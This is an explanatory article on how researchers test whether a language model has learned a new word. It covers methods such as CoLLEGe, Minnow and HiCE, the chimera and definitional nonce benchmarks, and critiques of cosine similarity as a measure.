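# How to test whether a language model has learned a new word

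## Teaching a language model a new word, and what a test should show

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Its vocabulary comes from the text its developers trained it on. That text ends at some date, and people go on coining words. Researchers have therefore worked on ways to teach a finished model a word that wasn't in that text, using a definition or a few example sentences. Like language teachers, they then need a way to tell whether the learner has learned the word.

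A language model represents a word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. For years, researchers usually tested whether a model had learned a new word by measuring how close the word's vector was to some reference vector. *CoLLEGe* (Teehan, Lake and Ren, 2024) instead proposed having the model define the word, fill in a blank with it, or match it to its slang meaning. How much such a test shows depends on how the researchers taught the word and on what "learned" means.

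Take an invented word, *trunnick*, and three sentences that use it:

- By noon a trunnick had spread under the umbrella stand.
- She mopped up the trunnick before anyone could slip on it.
- He shook his umbrella outside so as not to leave a trunnick in the hall.

Most readers will gather that a trunnick is the puddle a wet umbrella leaves indoors. *Trunnick* is the new word, the puddle is the concept, and the three lines are the example sentences, which some papers call "support sequences".

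### From text to probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole common words and fragments of rarer ones. The University of Washington's lecture slides *Tokenization* (2026) describe one way to choose the fragments, called byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters, merges the two neighbours that occur together most often, and repeats until the vocabulary is as large as the designers want. *Trunnick* would probably split into pieces such as *tr*, *unn* and *ick*, and each piece has associations from other words. Researchers who want to avoid these associations add one new token to the vocabulary, or replace the new word with a placeholder token, which can be a meaningless symbol or a made-up form such as "dax".

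Each token has an embedding, a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers. More exactly it has two, an input embedding for reading the token and an output embedding for predicting it. As the model works through "She mopped up the", its layers combine the input embeddings so far into one vector, *h*. The model then compares *h* with the output embedding *u* of every token in its vocabulary:

$$P(w \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\exp(h \cdot u_w)}{\sum_{v} \exp(h \cdot u_v)}$$

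The dot product of *h* and *u* is a number that is large when both vectors are long and point the same way. Dividing by the sum over all tokens *v* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A model needs a good input embedding to read a new token and a good output embedding to write it, but not every experiment supplies both. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), the model could read the new words but predict only tokens from the old vocabulary, so its ability to write with the new words could not be tested. In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026), the model could also produce the new tokens. After training on embeddings for "wug" and "wugs", Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model for text and images, continued "There is one wug on the left and two small" with "wugs on the right".

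Many tests never ask the model to write anything. They use the probability it gives to a whole text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Such products become tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead:

$$\log P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Suppose that after "The trunnick had dripped from a wet" the model gives "umbrella" a probability of 0.2 and "horse" 0.001. The natural logarithms are about −1.6 and −6.9. The test counts the option with the higher log probability, here "umbrella", as the model's answer. Every extra token adds another negative number to an option's score, so longer options tend to score lower unless the scoring corrects for length.

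### Four ways of teaching the word

The simplest method is to put the example sentences in the prompt. This is in-context learning, and it changes none of the model's parameters (the numbers set during training). Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used it as a baseline for their own method in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*. They gave Llama-3 8B a list of sentences with "dax" in place of the word to be learned. They acknowledge that a pretrained model may already associate some meaning with the form "dax", which would weaken the baseline. Teehan and colleagues used a new token with a random embedding, so that all the information about the word had to come from the sentences.

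Token tuning stores the word in the model. Researchers add a token and adjust only its embedding by gradient descent. They measure how badly the model predicts the training text and shift the embedding's numbers in the direction that reduces the error. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) points out an advantage of this method: the model's output stays identical whenever the new word does not appear. The amount of training varies widely. Teehan and colleagues took one or two steps on a few example sentences and found that taking many steps made the results worse. Hewitt and colleagues trained most of their new words on 2,100 examples each, built from 700 questions. A result for token tuning therefore means little unless the reader knows how much training the experimenters did.

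CoLLEGe, the method of Teehan and colleagues, replaces the gradient steps with a network that generates the embedding. It takes "She mopped up the trunnick before anyone could slip on it" and puts a mask over the new word. RoBERTa-Large, an older model whose training consisted of guessing masked words, turns the sentence into one vector per token, and one further trainable layer reworks these vectors into *h*<sub>i,t</sub>, for token *t* of sentence *i*. The network then averages twice, over the *n*<sub>i</sub> tokens of each sentence and over the *K* sentences:

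$$e_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i} h_{i,t}$$

Two separate linear projections turn this vector into an input embedding and an output embedding, and the system appends them to the embedding tables of LLaMA-2 7B, whose own parameters stay frozen. LLaMA itself need never see the example sentences. (HiCE and the additive method, two older techniques, also build a vector from context, but in the space of an earlier kind of word vector.)

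Teehan and colleagues trained the generator by using real words as stand-ins for new ones. They replaced a word in a passage with a new token, had the generator build the token's embedding from another sentence containing the word, and scored LLaMA on predicting the passage. Because they knew the original word, they could also add a penalty wherever LLaMA's predictions differed from those it makes with that word in place. At first the embeddings were far too long, probably because every training passage contained the new token, and a long output embedding makes a token probable nearly everywhere. Adding passages without the new token taught the generator when the token should not be predicted. After 28,000 training steps, the generator can produce an embedding for a new word in a single pass. Teehan and colleagues describe their evaluations as free of task-specific training. That is true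 of the training itself, but they chose the final version of the generator by its score on one of the evaluations, the fill-in-the-blank test.

Minnow, the method of Wang and colleagues, trains a model to learn words from context. Each training episode strings together several sentences, usually five, that share one word, which is replaced by a placeholder token. The model learns to predict each sentence from the ones before. The next episode uses the same placeholder for a different word, so the placeholder has no fixed meaning and the model has to infer the word from the sentences in that episode. When Wang and colleagues adapted Llama-3 8B with Minnow, they changed only the embeddings of two special tokens, the placeholder and the separator between sentences. They also trained small models from scratch on 5.8 million tokens of speech to children. Given a sentence and four new words, each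 with its own examples, these models matched the sentence to the right word 72% of the time. Unadapted Llama-3 8B, which was trained on far more text, scored 71%.

### The case for asking the model

Teehan and colleagues designed their tests because they were dissatisfied with earlier ones. Some researchers had checked whether the cosine similarity of embeddings (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, from −1 to 1) rose and fell with people's judgements of similarity in meaning. Others had measured how close the new embedding came to a "ground truth" vector from Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word one fixed vector. Teehan and colleagues call these "noisy proxy measures". Neither requires the model to use the word. They argue that current models use language in complicated ways, so a test should check whether the models can use the new word in complicated ways too. We test whether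 people have learned a word by having them define it or fill blanks with it, and we should test models the same way.

The first half of this seems right. An embedding is used in a particular model, and its closeness to a vector from another system is at best a hint of how well it will work. The second half assumes, though Teehan and colleagues don't say so, that a test valid for people is valid for models. A pupil who can define *trunnick* will almost certainly recognise one on the hall floor, so a teacher can ask one question and infer the rest, because these abilities tend to come together in people. They may not in a model. According to the "potemkin" argument, a model can correctly answer questions that would show a person understands a concept and still fail to apply it.

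Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attack the premise in general. A psychological or educational test is an instrument that its makers have calibrated on a defined population, they argue, and outside that population a score need not carry its usual meaning. A heart-rate monitor on a robot arm may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. Among their examples is the GRE, the American graduate admissions exam, from which Teehan and colleagues drew their blanks. The condition they want researchers to check is measurement invariance:

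$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Here *X* is the test score, *ξ* the ability behind it, *g* the test-taker's group, and *F* the distribution of scores. The condition is that test-takers with the same true ability should have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they come from. It fails if a model can match a person's score in a way that has little to do with knowing the word. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) also treats equivalence between people and models as something to test rather than assume.

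This premise is less of a problem for task-based tests than for personality questionnaires, which Sühr and colleagues use as their worked example. A personality score is only interesting as a sign of something hidden, but a correct definition of *trunnick* shows directly that the model can define the word, however it produced the definition. The premise starts to matter when someone infers from that one success that the model knows the word.

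Whether that move is justified depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits a benchmark into four parts: a phenomenon, a task that stands for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. For *trunnick*, the phenomenon might be knowledge of the word's meaning, the task a choice among four definitions, the metric the share of correct choices, and the claim "the model has learned the word". Any step from phenomenon to claim can fail. For instance, the four definitions may be too easy to tell apart, or the model's choice may depend on which is shortest. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, and only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid in this sense. In 61.2%, the phenomenon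 was a composite of several abilities, which they advise measuring separately.

### What "internalised" could mean

Word knowledge is made up of several abilities. Teehan and colleagues write about finding out how well people "have internalized a new concept", and "internalized" can cover at least five of them.

Recognition is the least demanding test, because the model only has to prefer *trunnick* to some other new word in "Mind the ___ by the coat rack, it's pouring out there." Wang and colleagues use a matching task of this kind, and they concede that a model can take a shortcut by matching sentences on topic, such as pairing one about umbrellas with another about umbrellas. They therefore added a test in which the examples and the question had no topic in common and only the part of speech could help. Llama-3 8B scored 64%, where guessing gives 50%, and 83% after Minnow training. This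 shows that the model can tell a new noun from a new verb, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the model knows *trunnick* has to do with puddles.

Defining the word means producing something like "the puddle a wet umbrella leaves indoors" without a list to choose from. Applying it means deciding about cases that the examples never mention. The tester has to check that the three example sentences settle each case, as they do for whether one could sail a boat on a trunnick. They leave open whether a dripping raincoat leaves a trunnick, so neither answer would count against the model. Writing with the word means using it in a new sentence that depends on its meaning. The fifth ability is keeping the word, which means doing any of these things once the example sentences are gone.

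Foreign-language teachers have long drawn such distinctions. In *Learning Vocabulary in Another Language*, Nation (2000) separates receptive knowledge, which is recalling a word's meaning when you see or hear it, from productive knowledge, which is recalling the word when you want to express its meaning. Nation applies this division to nine aspects of a word, including its spelling, its parts, its grammar and the words it commonly occurs with. For example, receptive knowledge of *underdeveloped* includes recognizing that it is made up of *under-*, *develop* and *-ed*, while productive knowledge includes judging when *developing* would be more polite.

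A 1929 experiment that Nation describes shows this difference in test scores. In it, 328 pupils learned 50 French words, half of the pupils from French to English and half from English to French. The first group averaged 15.1 when giving the English and 6.0 when giving the French. The second group, who had practised producing the French, still did better at giving the English, by 13.1 to 8.0. So the kind of test made more difference than the kind of learning. But Nation also warns against a common mistake in such comparisons, which is to test receptive knowledge with multiple choice and productive knowledge with a blank to fill in. The gap in scores could then come from either the direction of the question or the list of options.

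Comparisons between tests of language models can mislead in the same way. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested 21 models on recent Korean coinages and separately scored the words that appeared after a model's training data ended. On these later words, the 13 proprietary models on average defined 11.1% correctly from the word alone and 31.2% with one sentence of usage, but chose the right word from four to fill a blank 83.3% of the time. In Nation's terms, defining a word is receptive, going from form to meaning, while filling a blank is closer to productive. People find the productive direction harder. The models did far better at it, most likely because they could see four options and rule out some that didn't fit, and guessing alone would score 25%. Even for words a model could not define at all, the choice was right 85.9% of the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that "selection is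 weaker evidence than definition", and these results support that. For human learners, the research agenda *Understanding Vocabulary Acquisition, Instruction, and Assessment* similarly suggests that the contrast between recognising and recalling may describe vocabulary knowledge better than Nation's list of aspects does.

Even free writing can make a learner seem to know a word better than they do. Paribakht and Wesche (1993), in *Reading Comprehension and Second Language Development in a Comprehension-Based ESL Program*, devised a Vocabulary Knowledge Scale on which students place each word at one of five levels, from "I have never seen this word" to "I can use this word in a sentence". The top three levels require proof. A student who thinks he knows the meaning has to give a synonym or translation, and a wrong one moves him back to level two. In a trial with 37 students, some sentences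 written for the top level were so general that the markers could not tell whether the writer knew the word, so Paribakht and Wesche began requiring a meaning along with the sentence. A writing test for models needs a similar requirement, because a model could write "There was a trunnick in the hall" from grammar alone.

Language models can lose a new word, as people can, but not always in the same way. People forget gradually, and Nation reports an experiment in which learners scored very low on productive tests after three months. A model that has learned a word only from sentences in its prompt loses it as soon as those sentences are removed. An embedding from token tuning or CoLLEGe stays the same until someone changes it, but that doesn't show how much of the word's meaning it captured.

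## Similarity measures: comparing the new word's vector with a reference

Once a researcher has a vector for *trunnick*, the quickest check is to see where it lies among the vectors of known words. If it is close to *puddle* and *spill* and far from *limousine*, the method that built it has probably caught something of the meaning. Two tests from 2017 turn this check into a score. Both measure closeness by cosine similarity:

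$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The numerator of cosine similarity is the dot product, the same operation a language model uses to predict the next token. Dividing it by the lengths of the two vectors makes the result depend only on the angle between them. The vectors (2, 1) and (4, 2) point the same way and have a cosine of 1, while (2, 1) and (−1, 2) are at right angles and have a cosine of 0.

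A model's predictions depend on both the direction and the length of a word's vector, but cosine measures only direction, because length cancels out of the formula. Cosine could not have revealed, for example, that Teehan and colleagues' first CoLLEGe embeddings were far too long. People who use cosine usually reason that direction matters more than length.

The vectors in the 2017 tests come from Word2Vec. Its "skip-gram" version goes through a large text and adjusts each word's vector so that it predicts the words a few places to either side better than it predicts random words. As a result, words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Herbelot and Baroni (2017), in *High-risk learning*, ran it on 1.6 billion words of Wikipedia and got vectors of 400 numbers for 259,376 words. For pairs of familiar words, the cosines between these vectors had a rank correlation of 0.75 with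 people's similarity ratings. So cosine matches people's judgments fairly well when a word has plenty of data, but a new word appears in only a few sentences.

### Blends of two concepts

Lazaridou, Marelli and Baroni (2017), in *Multimodal word meaning induction from minimal exposure to natural text*, studied how well people and a vector model learn words from very short passages. Their dataset uses "chimeras", which are invented blends of two related concepts, so no participant can know the word beforehand. Buck and Vlachos (2021), in *Trajectory-Based Meta-Learning for Out-Of-Vocabulary Word Embedding Learning*, describe how the dataset was built. Each chimera pairs one concept, such as a gorilla, with another, such as a bear, taken from a list of terms ranked by their similarity to the first. Each passage contains two, four or six real sentences. In this example, half are about gorillas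 and half about bears, and a made-up word such as "mohalk" replaces the names of both animals. The dataset has 33 chimeras.

Herbelot and Baroni print one item in full, "valtuor", which is a cross between a cucumber and celery. One of its two sentences puts it in a sandwich with canned sardines, and the other lists it near low-fat dairy products. After reading such sentences, people rated how similar the new thing was to six "probe" words. On average, 143 people rated each chimera. The last column below contains invented model results to show how the scoring works.

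| Probe | People's rating | People's rank | Rank by cosine (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| rhubarb | 3.00 | 1 | 2 |
| onion | 2.86 | 2 | 1 |
| strawberry | 2.14 | 3 | 3 |
| cushion | 1.71 | 4 | 5 |
| pear | 1.43 | 5 | 4 |
| limousine | 1.29 | 6 | 6 |

To score a method, the tester has it build a vector for *valtuor* from the sentences, computes the cosine of that vector with each probe's vector, and ranks the probes. Spearman's rank correlation then compares this order with people's:

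$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of probes and *d* is the difference between a probe's two ranks. In the table, four probes have ranks that differ by 1, so the sum is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89. ρ is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The final score is the average over all passages.

People rated a valtuor as more like a cushion than like a pear, even though a valtuor is something you put in a sandwich, so a method that ranks the pear higher loses points. A method can also score well on this item with very crude knowledge. If a vector encoded only that a valtuor is food, the four foods would tie for first place and the cushion and limousine would tie for last. With tied probes sharing their average rank, that vector would score 0.62. This is only one item out of hundreds, but no method discussed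 below averages more than 0.44.

Lazaridou and colleagues found that people learned efficiently from these short passages and that the vector model behaved very similarly. They were studying human learning, so people's ratings were a natural standard. Later researchers used these ratings as a benchmark for machines, which is a more demanding use of the ratings.

### Finding a known word again

Chimera sentences come from ordinary text and may reveal little about the word. Herbelot and Baroni wanted a test in which the context is as informative as possible, so they built the "definitional nonce" test from encyclopedia definitions. (A nonce word is one made up for a single occasion.) It works like this:

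1. They took Wikipedia articles with one-word titles, such as *Insulin*, and kept the first sentence of each: "Insulin is a peptide hormone produced by beta cells in the pancreas."
2. They discarded short sentences and rare titles, sampled 1,000 of the rest and removed by hand those that were not really definitions. They used 700 for tuning and 300 for testing.
3. In the table of word vectors they renamed the existing vector for *insulin* as the "gold" vector, and gave *insulin* a new, random one.
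4. The method under test built a fresh vector for *insulin* from the definition alone.
5. They ranked all the other vectors by their closeness to the fresh one and noted where the gold vector came.

If the gold vector is the nearest of all, its rank is 1. The score is the mean reciprocal rank over the *N* test words:

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}$$

A rank of 1 contributes 1 to the sum, a rank of 10 contributes 0.1, and a rank of 500 contributes almost nothing. If a method ranked 21 of the 300 words first and the rest very low, its MRR would be 0.07, close to the best result in the papers covered here. It is better to also look at the median rank, which shows how the method does on a typical word.

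The gold vector gives this test a clear target, which the chimeras lack, but *insulin* is not really a new word. Khodak, Saunshi and colleagues (2018) point out in *A La Carte Embedding* that the test assumes leaving one word out of the training text would hardly change the other vectors. Word2Vec learned its vectors for *hormone* and *pancreas* from a text full of *insulin*, so those vectors already carry some information about the word. A method that combines them may therefore produce an accurate vector for *insulin* more easily than for a word that never appeared in the training text.

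### Four ways to build the vector

The simplest method, called the additive method, averages the vectors of the words around the new one. It is the same double average that CoLLEGe uses, but with Word2Vec vectors. For *trunnick*, it would average *noon*, *spread*, *umbrella*, *stand* and the other words in the example sentences. It would also include function words such as *the* and *a*, which causes a problem. Khodak and colleagues explain that word vectors share a few common directions, so adding many of them together strengthens the shared part and obscures what is particular to each word. Removing function words helps, but content words also contain some of the shared part.

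Herbelot and Baroni's own method, Nonce2Vec, starts from the additive vector and trains it further with Word2Vec on the few sentences available. It changes only the new word's vector, starting with a learning rate 40 times the usual one and reducing it as more examples arrive. Herbelot and Baroni call this "high-risk learning" because large updates based on little data can quickly move a vector to the right area or far from it.

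Khodak and colleagues instead learned how to correct the average. For a common word they already have a good vector *v*<sub>w</sub>, and they can also compute the additive vector from its contexts. They look for the matrix *A* that best turns one into the other across the whole vocabulary:

$$v_w \approx A\, v_w^{\text{additive}}$$

Learning *A* is ordinary linear regression. They then multiply a new word's additive vector by *A*. The matrix can shrink the directions that all words share and keep the informative ones, without anyone having to identify them in advance.

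HiCE goes further in the same direction. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Few-Shot Representation Learning for Out-Of-Vocabulary Words*, replaced the matrix with a small neural network. In each training step they took a word with a reliable vector, hid it in a few sentences that contain it, and had the network predict the vector. The network processes each sentence, combines the results across sentences, and can also use the word's spelling. They trained it to make the cosine as large as possible:

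$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_w \sum_{S} \cos\big(F_\theta(S, C_w),\, T_w\big)$$

*T*<sub>w</sub> is the reliable vector, *S* a sample of sentences, *C*<sub>w</sub> the spelling, and *F* the network with parameters *θ*. Here the method learns from cosine similarity, and the tester uses the same measure to score it.

The table puts the results together. Khodak and colleagues report the first five rows, and Hu and colleagues the last two.

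| Method | Nonce: MRR | Nonce: median rank | Chimeras, 2 sentences | 4 sentences | 6 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec, unmodified | 0.00007 | 111,012 | 0.146 | 0.246 | 0.250 |
| Additive | 0.009 | 3,381 | 0.363 | 0.370 | 0.360 |
| Additive, no function words | 0.037 | 861 | 0.338 | 0.362 | 0.408 |
| Nonce2Vec | 0.049 | 623 | 0.332 | 0.367 | 0.389 |
| À la carte | 0.071 | 165.5 | 0.363 | 0.384 | 0.394 |
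| HiCE, best version | – | – | 0.378 | 0.405 | 0.431 |
| Well-trained vector of one parent concept | – | – | 0.416 | 0.438 | 0.443 |

The methods perform very differently on the nonce test. Ordinary Word2Vec learns almost nothing from one definition and does little better than a random vector, which would put the gold vector around rank 130,000. À la carte typically puts the gold vector among the nearest 0.1% of the vocabulary. That is impressive, but 164 other words are still closer to the new vector than the right answer is, and the rank doesn't show which words they are.

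On the chimeras, unmodified Word2Vec still scores well below the other methods from the nonce test, which score close together. With six sentences, plain averaging without function words beats both Nonce2Vec and à la carte. Khodak and colleagues don't find this surprising, because they fitted à la carte's matrix to recover word vectors rather than to match human ratings. Herbelot and Baroni attribute Nonce2Vec's result to sentences that reveal little about the new word. When those come first, Nonce2Vec makes its largest updates from poor evidence. A method's ranking therefore depends a good deal on which of the two similarity tests the researcher picks.

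Khodak and colleagues also tested how much each extra sentence helps. They took 455 rare but real words from a dataset of human similarity ratings and gave each method between 1 and 128 sentences per word. À la carte did better than the additive method and its variants. Word2Vec did better still, with a correlation of 0.45, when they retrained it from scratch with all the sentences included, so even à la carte was missing some of the information in the sentences.

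Hu and colleagues also looked at the nearest neighbours of a few vectors, which can be more revealing than a correlation. For *cello*, the additive vector's closest words were *the*, *and*, *to*, *of* and *in*, while HiCE's were *piano*, *orchestral*, *clarinet*, *virtuoso* and *violin*. For *scooter*, HiCE's neighbours included *cars*, *motorhomes* and *bmw*. HiCE's neighbours are a big improvement, but the example sentence for *scooter* contains "vehicles like bmw c1 scooter", so HiCE could have copied at least *bmw* from it.

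### How much a chimera score depends on the passage

HiCE scores 0.431 with six sentences, within 3% of the 0.443 in the last row, which Hu and colleagues treat as an upper bound. As Buck and Vlachos point out, that row uses the vector of one parent, for example the gorilla, and a creature that is half gorilla and half bear ought to have a different vector. A method that captured the blend could in principle score higher, so HiCE's closeness to 0.443 doesn't show that it has learned nearly everything there is to learn from the sentences.

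This row's low score is more worrying. Word2Vec had trained on many occurrences of the parent word, yet its vector only reached 0.44. Some of the shortfall must come from the missing half of the blend, and some from noise in ratings like the cushion's. Neither reflects how well a method learns from few examples. Once methods score this close to a fully trained vector, it is hard to use the test to distinguish good methods from very good ones.

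Chance also affects the scores. Buck and Vlachos trained HiCE ten times from different random starting points, with the same extra step that Hu and colleagues used to adapt it to new text. With two sentences, they got 0.357 on average. Hu and colleagues had reported 0.378, possibly from a lucky run. The published figures lay outside the 95% confidence intervals for all three passage lengths. The 0.02 gap is about as large as HiCE's advantage over à la carte.

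Then they ranked the two-sentence passages by how well the methods did on them. One passage, for a blend of broccoli and spinach, mentions fields full of produce and soaking leaves in cold water. Its average score was 0.98. Another, for a blend of refrigerator and closet, consists of a rule about storing security materials and a sentence about there being "fewer of those". It scored −0.68, meaning that the cosines tended to reverse the order in which people ranked the probes. The methods largely agreed on which passages were hard, with their rankings of the passages correlating at 0.89.

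So chimera scores vary mostly with the sentences and little with the method. Buck and Vlachos suggest that choosing good example sentences may matter more than improving the learning algorithm. They tried to predict a passage's score from its share of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, but the correlation was only 0.12, so informativeness must depend on more than the share of content words. Anyone comparing chimera scores from two papers should check that both used the same passages.

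### When there is no reference, or the wrong one

*Trunnick* has no gold vector. To get one, we would have to wait until thousands of people had written about trunnicks and then train Word2Vec on what they wrote, and by then the word would no longer be new. Herbelot and Baroni needed a reliable target, so they accepted only words that occurred at least 200 times in a large collection of web pages. The nonce test can therefore show that a method works on existing words treated as new, but it can't produce a score for an actual new word. The chimera test avoids this problem by using human ratings, but someone has to collect them for every word.

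A tester could still ask whether the vector for *trunnick* is close to *puddle*. Here the trouble is what Word2Vec counts as close. It learns from surroundings, and opposites often share them. Soup can be too hot or too cold, and almost any sentence about one temperature would work with the other. As a toy example, give each word two numbers, the first for its topic and the second for what distinguishes it within the topic:

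$$\text{hot} = (3, 1), \qquad \text{cold} = (3, -1), \qquad \cos = \frac{9 - 1}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = 0.8$$

The words are exact opposites on the coordinate that a definition would care about, yet their cosine is high.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, make the same argument in general form. They are concerned with social scientists who use cosine between documents to measure things like novelty or creativity. Split each vector into a part *c* that carries what the researcher wants to measure and a part *z* for everything else, such as topic, style and length. The cosine is then

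$$\cos(e_i, e_j) = \frac{c_i \cdot c_j + z_i \cdot z_j}{\sqrt{\|c_i\|^2 + \|z_i\|^2}\,\sqrt{\|c_j\|^2 + \|z_j\|^2}}$$

When *z* is much larger than *c*, the result mostly reflects shared topic. Li and colleagues add that even if researchers isolated *c* perfectly, they would still need evidence that an angle is the right way to compare two values of it.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), which uses vectors for whole sentences, gives an example where cosine similarity handles negation poorly. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original. Negating one of the sentences gave 0.98, so the measure rated the negation as a smaller change than the added emphasis. This is a single pair of sentences, and the effect may be weaker in shorter ones, where a "not" makes up more of the text.

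Li and colleagues recommend checking discriminant validity, which means showing that a score does not simply reflect something else. A test of *trunnick* could do this by comparing its vector with words that share its topic (*umbrella*, *raincoat*, *doormat*) and words for the same kind of thing (*puddle*, *spill*, *leak*). A vector that had captured the meaning should be closer to the second set. The probes for *valtuor* make a much easier test, since two of the six are a limousine and a cushion.

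### Dominant dimensions and common words

Raising the shared 3 to 30 in the toy vectors for *hot* and *cold* increases their cosine from 0.8 to 0.998, because that coordinate is now much larger than the rest. If every word in the vocabulary has a number like that in the same position, every pair of words will have a cosine close to 1.

Real language models have such dimensions. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reviews the earlier evidence. In 2019, Ethayarajh showed that vectors from BERT and GPT-2 occupy a narrow cone, so even two random sentences have a high cosine. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel traced much of this problem to a few "rogue dimensions" and corrected the cosine by putting all the dimensions on a common scale.

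Parupudi measured how much this matters using 19 models that turn sentences into vectors, 19 ways of comparing the vectors, and seven datasets of sentence pairs with known answers. In ten of the models, the variation was spread fairly evenly over the dimensions, and no alternative was more than trivially better than cosine. In the other nine, a few directions dominated, and the best alternative's rank correlation with the known answers was on average 0.055 higher than cosine's. A measure that compares only the order of the coordinates within each vector did nearly as well, because one huge number can't outweigh the others when only its rank counts. The share of variance in the single largest dimension had a correlation of 0.95 with the size of the gain. When Parupudi removed the dominant directions, cosine regained most of its lost performance.

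Most of the models whose results favoured cosine had been trained to produce vectors that are compared by cosine. Most of the plain language models, including Qwen2.5-7B, were in the other group, and these are the models people want to teach new words. Parupudi studied vectors for whole sentences, though, and the vectors in the embedding table, which holds the new token's vector, may be distributed differently. A researcher who plans to use cosines on the embedding table should first measure how its vectors are distributed, which takes one line of arithmetic.

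Word frequency can also distort the result. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compared BERT's cosines with human judgements and found that cosine underestimates the similarity of frequent words, both to other words and to other uses of the same word. The effect remained after controlling for multiple meanings. In a chimera-style test, this could rank common probes too low and rare ones too high, whatever the new word means.

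Several researchers have proposed replacements for cosine. Ai (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, derives a measure called *recos*, which gives a perfect score whenever the coordinates of two vectors rise and fall in the same order. Across 11 models, it agreed with human judgements of sentence similarity better than cosine did. Parupudi's results suggest that such a gain should depend heavily on the model. *Rethinking Word Similarity* (2025) trains a classifier to recognise words from their vectors and treats two words as similar if the classifier tends to confuse them. This method requires training a classifier, whereas one of cosine's main attractions is that it needs no training. Neither proposal helps when there is no reference vector.

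### Same predictions, different cosines

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that some models' vectors are not uniquely determined, whereas the objections so far assume that a word's vector is. Its example is a recommender system that gives every viewer and every film a vector and predicts the viewer's interest in the film from the dot product of the two.

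Take two films, P = (1, 1) and Q = (1, −1), and a viewer (3, 1). The predictions are 3 + 1 = 4 for P and 3 − 1 = 2 for Q. The cosine between the films is 0, so they seem unrelated. Now stretch the first axis of the film vectors threefold, and shrink the first axis of the viewer vectors to match:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Film P | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Film Q | (1, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Viewer | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
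| Prediction for P | 4 | 4 |
| Prediction for Q | 2 | 2 |
| Cosine of P and Q | 0 | 0.8 |

The system recommends exactly what it did before, but the films are now close relatives. No data about viewers could tell us which cosine is right. In matrix form, if *A* holds one set of vectors and *B* the other, then for any diagonal matrix *D* with no zeros on its diagonal

$$(A D)(D^{-1} B^\top) = A B^\top$$

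so the predictions stay the same while the cosines change with *D*.

Whether this freedom survives training depends on how developers apply the penalty they usually add to discourage large numbers. If the penalty applies to the product *AB*<sup>⊤</sup>, stretching and shrinking don't affect it, so any *D* is as good as another. Steck and colleagues show that when the vectors have as many dimensions as there are films, one permitted choice makes the cosine between any two different films exactly zero. If the penalty applies to the two sets of vectors separately, there is only one solution apart from rotations, which don't change cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether that solution's cosines are the best guide to meaning. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups, choosing a different permitted rescaling greatly changed which items seemed to belong together.

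Word2Vec has much the same structure, because it predicts a neighbouring word from the dot product of two vectors. Its training objective doesn't fix the scale of the axes either. The random starting point and the small steps of training determine the scale in practice. The resulting cosines still correlated at 0.75 with people's ratings, so a measure that is arbitrary in principle can work quite well.

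The proof does not carry over directly to a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. In the recommender, a film's vector is used only in a dot product, so a change on one side can cancel a change on the other. An input embedding in a transformer goes through many layers that repeatedly divide the vector by its size. Stretching one coordinate therefore alters all the others, and no simple adjustment elsewhere undoes this exactly. Output embeddings are closer to the film vectors, because the model takes their dot product with its final vector *h*. In models like LLaMA, *h* is first scaled by learned multipliers, one per coordinate, which could absorb a stretch of the output embeddings without changing any prediction. But the starting point and the penalties used in training still determine one particular scale. Steck and colleagues reasonably expect deep models to have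 similar problems or worse, because different layers may get different penalties.

### Whether closer vectors work better

This would matter little if vectors with better similarity scores also worked better in use. Hu and colleagues partly tested whether they do by giving the vectors to systems that label names (of proteins, for instance) or parts of speech in text. HiCE came first on all three labelling datasets, as it had on the chimeras.

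Below first place, how well the chimera and labelling rankings agree depends on the labelling task. For the five older methods in their comparison, the rank correlation between six-sentence chimera scores and labelling scores is 0.9 for unusual names, 0.6 for biomedical names and −0.1 for parts of speech in tweets. (These figures use the additive method with function words left in.) Five methods are too few for the exact numbers to mean much, but the rankings clearly disagree about FastText, which builds a word's vector from its spelling. It had the worst chimera score of all but beat the other four at parts of speech, probably because an ending such as *-ly* reveals a word's grammar without revealing its meaning.

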